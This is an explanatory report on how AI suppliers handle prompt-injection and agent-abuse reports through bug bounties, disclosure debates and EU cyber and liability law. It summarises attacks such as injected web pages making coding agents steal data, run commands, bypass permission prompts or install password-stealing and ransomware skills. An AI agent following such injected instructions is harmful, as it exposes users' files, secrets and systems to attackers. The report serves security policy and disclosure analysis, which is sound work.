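Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a copy from March 2025, covered harmful uses of working features. They defined an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. According to the rules, such features often should not be disabled but do need protections. The rules therefore allowed a payment and a fix even when Google didn't consider the feature a vulnerability.

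Google ran its AI rewards as part of this abuse programme until it gave them a separate one, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The new programme uses one reward table for abuse and security, so researchers no longer earn less if Google files their report under abuse. OpenAI also moves reports between its safety and security programmes. Because its CVE policy excludes model safety issues, a researcher could earn a safety bounty for an attack that never gets a CVE ID.

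Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. In its Microsoft 365 event, Microsoft excluded issues it could resolve by changing the documentation alone. With its payment, Anthropic at least recognises that the researcher found something users needed to know, although $100 gives few people a reason to look for unclear warnings.

Suppliers can also respond to a report by saying they already know about the problem, which neither accepts nor rejects the report. Willison noted in November 2025 that Google's page for Antigravity, its code editor with a built-in agent, listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues". Google was working on them, so it would not pay for further reports. It had also marked one person's report, apparently about a similar attack, as intended behaviour. The two responses are hard to reconcile,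 because only calling the problem a known issue implies that the product will change.

In May 2026 Anthropic warned researchers that it was preparing a broad fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt, and that it would probably close new reports as duplicates. Paying only once for reports of the same underlying weakness is sensible. But users may wait a long time for the fix, and meanwhile researchers have less reason to look for urgent cases.

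Google did fix more specific flaws in Antigravity. CyberScoop (2026) reported in April that Google had patched a flaw that let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. Pillar Security had exploited it by combining prompt injection with Antigravity's permission to create files.

### Should researchers report every successful injection privately?

Most suppliers ask for coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the supplier first and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, argues that this practice misleads users when a report only describes another successful prompt. He reasons that suppliers can block a particular prompt but cannot fix prompt injection itself, so someone will soon find another prompt that works,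 "often the same day". If the supplier then announces a fix, users believe the danger has passed when the agent is about as exposed as before.

Bargury regards the exposure as a design choice, because an attacker who takes control of an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user. Companies need vivid examples to decide how much power to give an agent, and private reports keep those examples from them. Bargury therefore wants researchers to treat injections like malware. Researchers who find a new virus share it, or at least its hash, so that others can defend themselves, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows.

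One weakness in the comparison is that a hash of an injected prompt is almost useless for defence, because attackers can easily reword the prompt. Publishing a virus's hash helps people block the file without giving attackers a copy, whereas publishing an injected prompt gives them something they can use immediately. Researchers could describe the attack without quoting the prompt, but that might not provide the vivid example Bargury wants.

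Private notice is also useful when the supplier can fix part of the system around the model. Microsoft stopped its Semantic Kernel agents from copying files to arbitrary places, and Anthropic closed a channel that let Claude Code publish a pipeline's secrets. Publishing earlier would have exposed users before those fixes. Bargury accepts this, and wants disclosures to describe an agent's architecture instead of a specific prompt.

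The remaining disagreement is about injections that reveal no new design fault. Bargury gives no data for the claim that replacement injections appear within a day, and the low success rates against the newest Claude models suggest that some suppliers have made replacements harder to find. But AI Now's hostile library worked on several models without changes, so a supplier that blocks one published prompt cannot assume it has dealt with the attack.

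Researchers can still publish their findings after coordinated disclosure. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* asks for reasonable notice before publication but adds, "we buy bugs, not silence". Anthropic's bounty policy supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. That condition is hard to justify when Anthropic has declined a report as intended behaviour, because there is no repair to wait for. A researcher who publishes after a repair could answer much of Bargury's criticism by explaining what the supplier blocked and what an attacker could still do.

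### Does "by design" let suppliers avoid repairs?

Critics of the "by design" answer object that it explains why an agent behaves as it does without showing that the design is acceptable. The supplier saves the cost of a repair, while users bear the harm from an attack. Critics can also point to the right of first refusal and the MCP dispute, in which several maintainers each left the repair to someone else.

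Arguing about the label can also take longer than making a change. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the CVE Program's forum that engineers may spend more time deciding whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it would take. Nims was talking about ordinary flaws, but a supplier could likewise add a list of MCP servers to a trust prompt before anyone agreed whether the old prompt was a vulnerability.

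Suppliers answer that calling every dangerous feature a flaw would make real flaws harder to find. If every agent that can run a skill had a CVE ID for that ability, scanners would mark all of them as vulnerable, with no safe version to install. An alert about a broken sandbox would be lost among alerts that nobody could act on. Suppliers also have to read the reports. Patchstack, a CNA for the website software WordPress, says more submissions now try to qualify under its rules on technical grounds. Participants in the CVE forum complained of duplicates and false reports, many of them written with AI.

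The answer is persuasive about CVE IDs, though Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security replied to it at the forum. He argued that the catalogue exists to name flaws and that its growth is not a sign of failure, since only a small share of records requires urgent action. Companies can sort the records by risk, but they would still struggle with those that describe a product's normal operation and offer no fix.

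Declining to call a dangerous feature a vulnerability doesn't justify leaving it unchanged. Microsoft blocked macros and npm stopped running dependencies' install scripts without declaring the old behaviour a vulnerability. A supplier worried about misleading alerts can do the same. It can also pay the person who suggested the change, as Google does through its abuse category.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

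*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for digital products on the EU market, including software sold on its own and products from suppliers based elsewhere. The Act covers a hosted service if the service's supplier designed it for a product that could not perform one of its functions without the service. Claude Code runs on the user's computer but depends on a model on Anthropic's servers, so the Act would probably treat the two as one product. It would not normally cover an unpaid author who shares a skill as a hobby.

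The duties begin at different times, and the EU's revised law on liability for defective products has its own date.

| Law | Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Sell products with secure default settings | From 11 December 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Compensate people for certain damage from defective products, including software | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

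The EU kept to the first date. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page confirms that the reporting duty applies, and *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the platform was running by 14 September. That month, *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) still gave December 2027 for the rest of the Act. The liability date comes from the directive as adopted in 2024.

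#### A broader definition of vulnerability

The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Unlike the CVE definition, it does not require anyone to violate a security policy. It therefore leaves out the main question in the disputes over agents, which is what the user had implicitly authorised. A tendency to follow instructions on a stranger's web page could easily be a "susceptibility", and the definition has no exception for behaviour that the supplier intended or documented.

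A supplier can object that this reading is too broad, because any program that runs code is susceptible to bad code. The Act partly meets this objection by limiting what suppliers must do about vulnerabilities. From December 2027, for example, they must not sell a product with *known exploitable* vulnerabilities, meaning ones that an attacker could effectively use under practical conditions. A vulnerability that can be exploited only in a laboratory might not qualify. Authorities and courts have yet to decide how "susceptibility" applies to a language model.

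#### Reporting attacks that are already happening

A supplier must report a vulnerability when it learns of reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the steps.

1. Within 24 hours of learning about the attack, the supplier sends an early warning.
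2. Within 72 hours, it sends general information and a first assessment.
3. No later than 14 days after a repair or other corrective measure is available, it sends a final report.

The supplier files these notifications through one platform, which passes them to ENISA and the responsible national response teams. The part of the article that Brombach quotes requires the supplier to notify only the authorities, although he describes this as a public report. A separate part requires the supplier to inform affected users. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, so suppliers cannot wait for the 2027 rules before reporting.

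A researcher's demonstration does not trigger the duty to report, because the researcher is not a malicious actor. Cato's ransomware test and AI Now's hostile library would not have required a report. If a criminal used a web page to make Claude Code upload someone's billing records, Anthropic would have to consider whether the attack had exploited a vulnerability as the Act defines it. Anthropic could not settle that question by pointing out that it describes auto mode as a best effort.

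The password-stealing invoice skill is a harder case. A supplier could argue that the skill exploited the user's trust rather than a weakness in the agent. But suppliers also have to report severe incidents affecting a product's security, which can include the execution of malicious code on a user's system. One example in the Act's recitals is an attacker putting malicious code into the channel through which a manufacturer releases updates. A supplier's own plugin marketplace resembles such a channel in some ways. It is much less certain that a supplier would have to report a malicious skill that a user found elsewhere, and calling it "misuse" would not settle the question.

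Reporting duties apply to some open-source projects. ENISA explains that "stewards", organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use, must report to the extent that they take part in a product's development. The OpenClaw Foundation could be one, depending on its role in the project.

#### Secure defaults from 2027

From 11 December 2027, suppliers must sell products with a secure default configuration if their risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. They can agree otherwise with a business customer for a made-to-order product. The Act does not specify whether an agent has to ask before each command or run inside a sandbox.

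This requirement could matter more for agents than the definition of a vulnerability. Under the CVE rules, a CNA may excuse a dangerous default that is well documented and widely known, but the Act's requirement has no matching exception. If the Act applies to OpenClaw, its default of running commands without approval or a sandbox would be hard to defend as secure. Anthropic could argue that Claude Code's auto mode is secure because its classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. A regulator might accept that, or might also expect a sandbox.

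### The revised Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act governs how suppliers make and maintain their products. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation after a product has harmed someone, and it expressly treats software as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that the supplier was careless.

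A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the supplier presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. The supplier's documentation is therefore relevant but not decisive. According to the directive's recitals, a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This limits the "documented feature" defence, although a supplier could still argue that people don't expect an agent to protect them from a skill they chose to install.

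If a product defect contributed to the damage, the supplier also cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that a criminal contributed too. Suppliers cannot exclude this liability in their terms of use. The user's own carelessness can reduce or remove the compensation, so a court might treat a user who clicked through a clear warning differently from one whose agent fetched a hostile page overnight.

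The directive is much narrower in the damage it covers, which is limited to death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the victim does not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. If the ransomware in Cato's altered skill destroyed someone's family photographs, the owner might have a claim. An accountant who lost business invoices would not have one under this directive. Nor would someone whose passwords a thief had only copied, because privacy violations and purely financial losses are not enough by themselves. Many of the disputes about coding agents concern those losses, so victims would have to rely on contracts or other national laws.

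Courts will be able to order a supplier to disclose relevant evidence, and will be able to presume a defect if it refuses. Records of earlier reports that the supplier closed as "informative" could become important evidence. If the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage, the court must also presume a defect unless the supplier disproves it. Once the secure-default duty applies, a dangerous default might support this presumption.

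Neither the secure-default duty nor the revised directive applied yet on 5 December 2026, so no court can have applied either to an agent. Judges will have to decide how safe people can expect a product to be when it reads strangers' text and acts on it. They may also have to decide whether the old or the new liability rules cover an agent that a user installed before 9 December and that its supplier has updated every week since.
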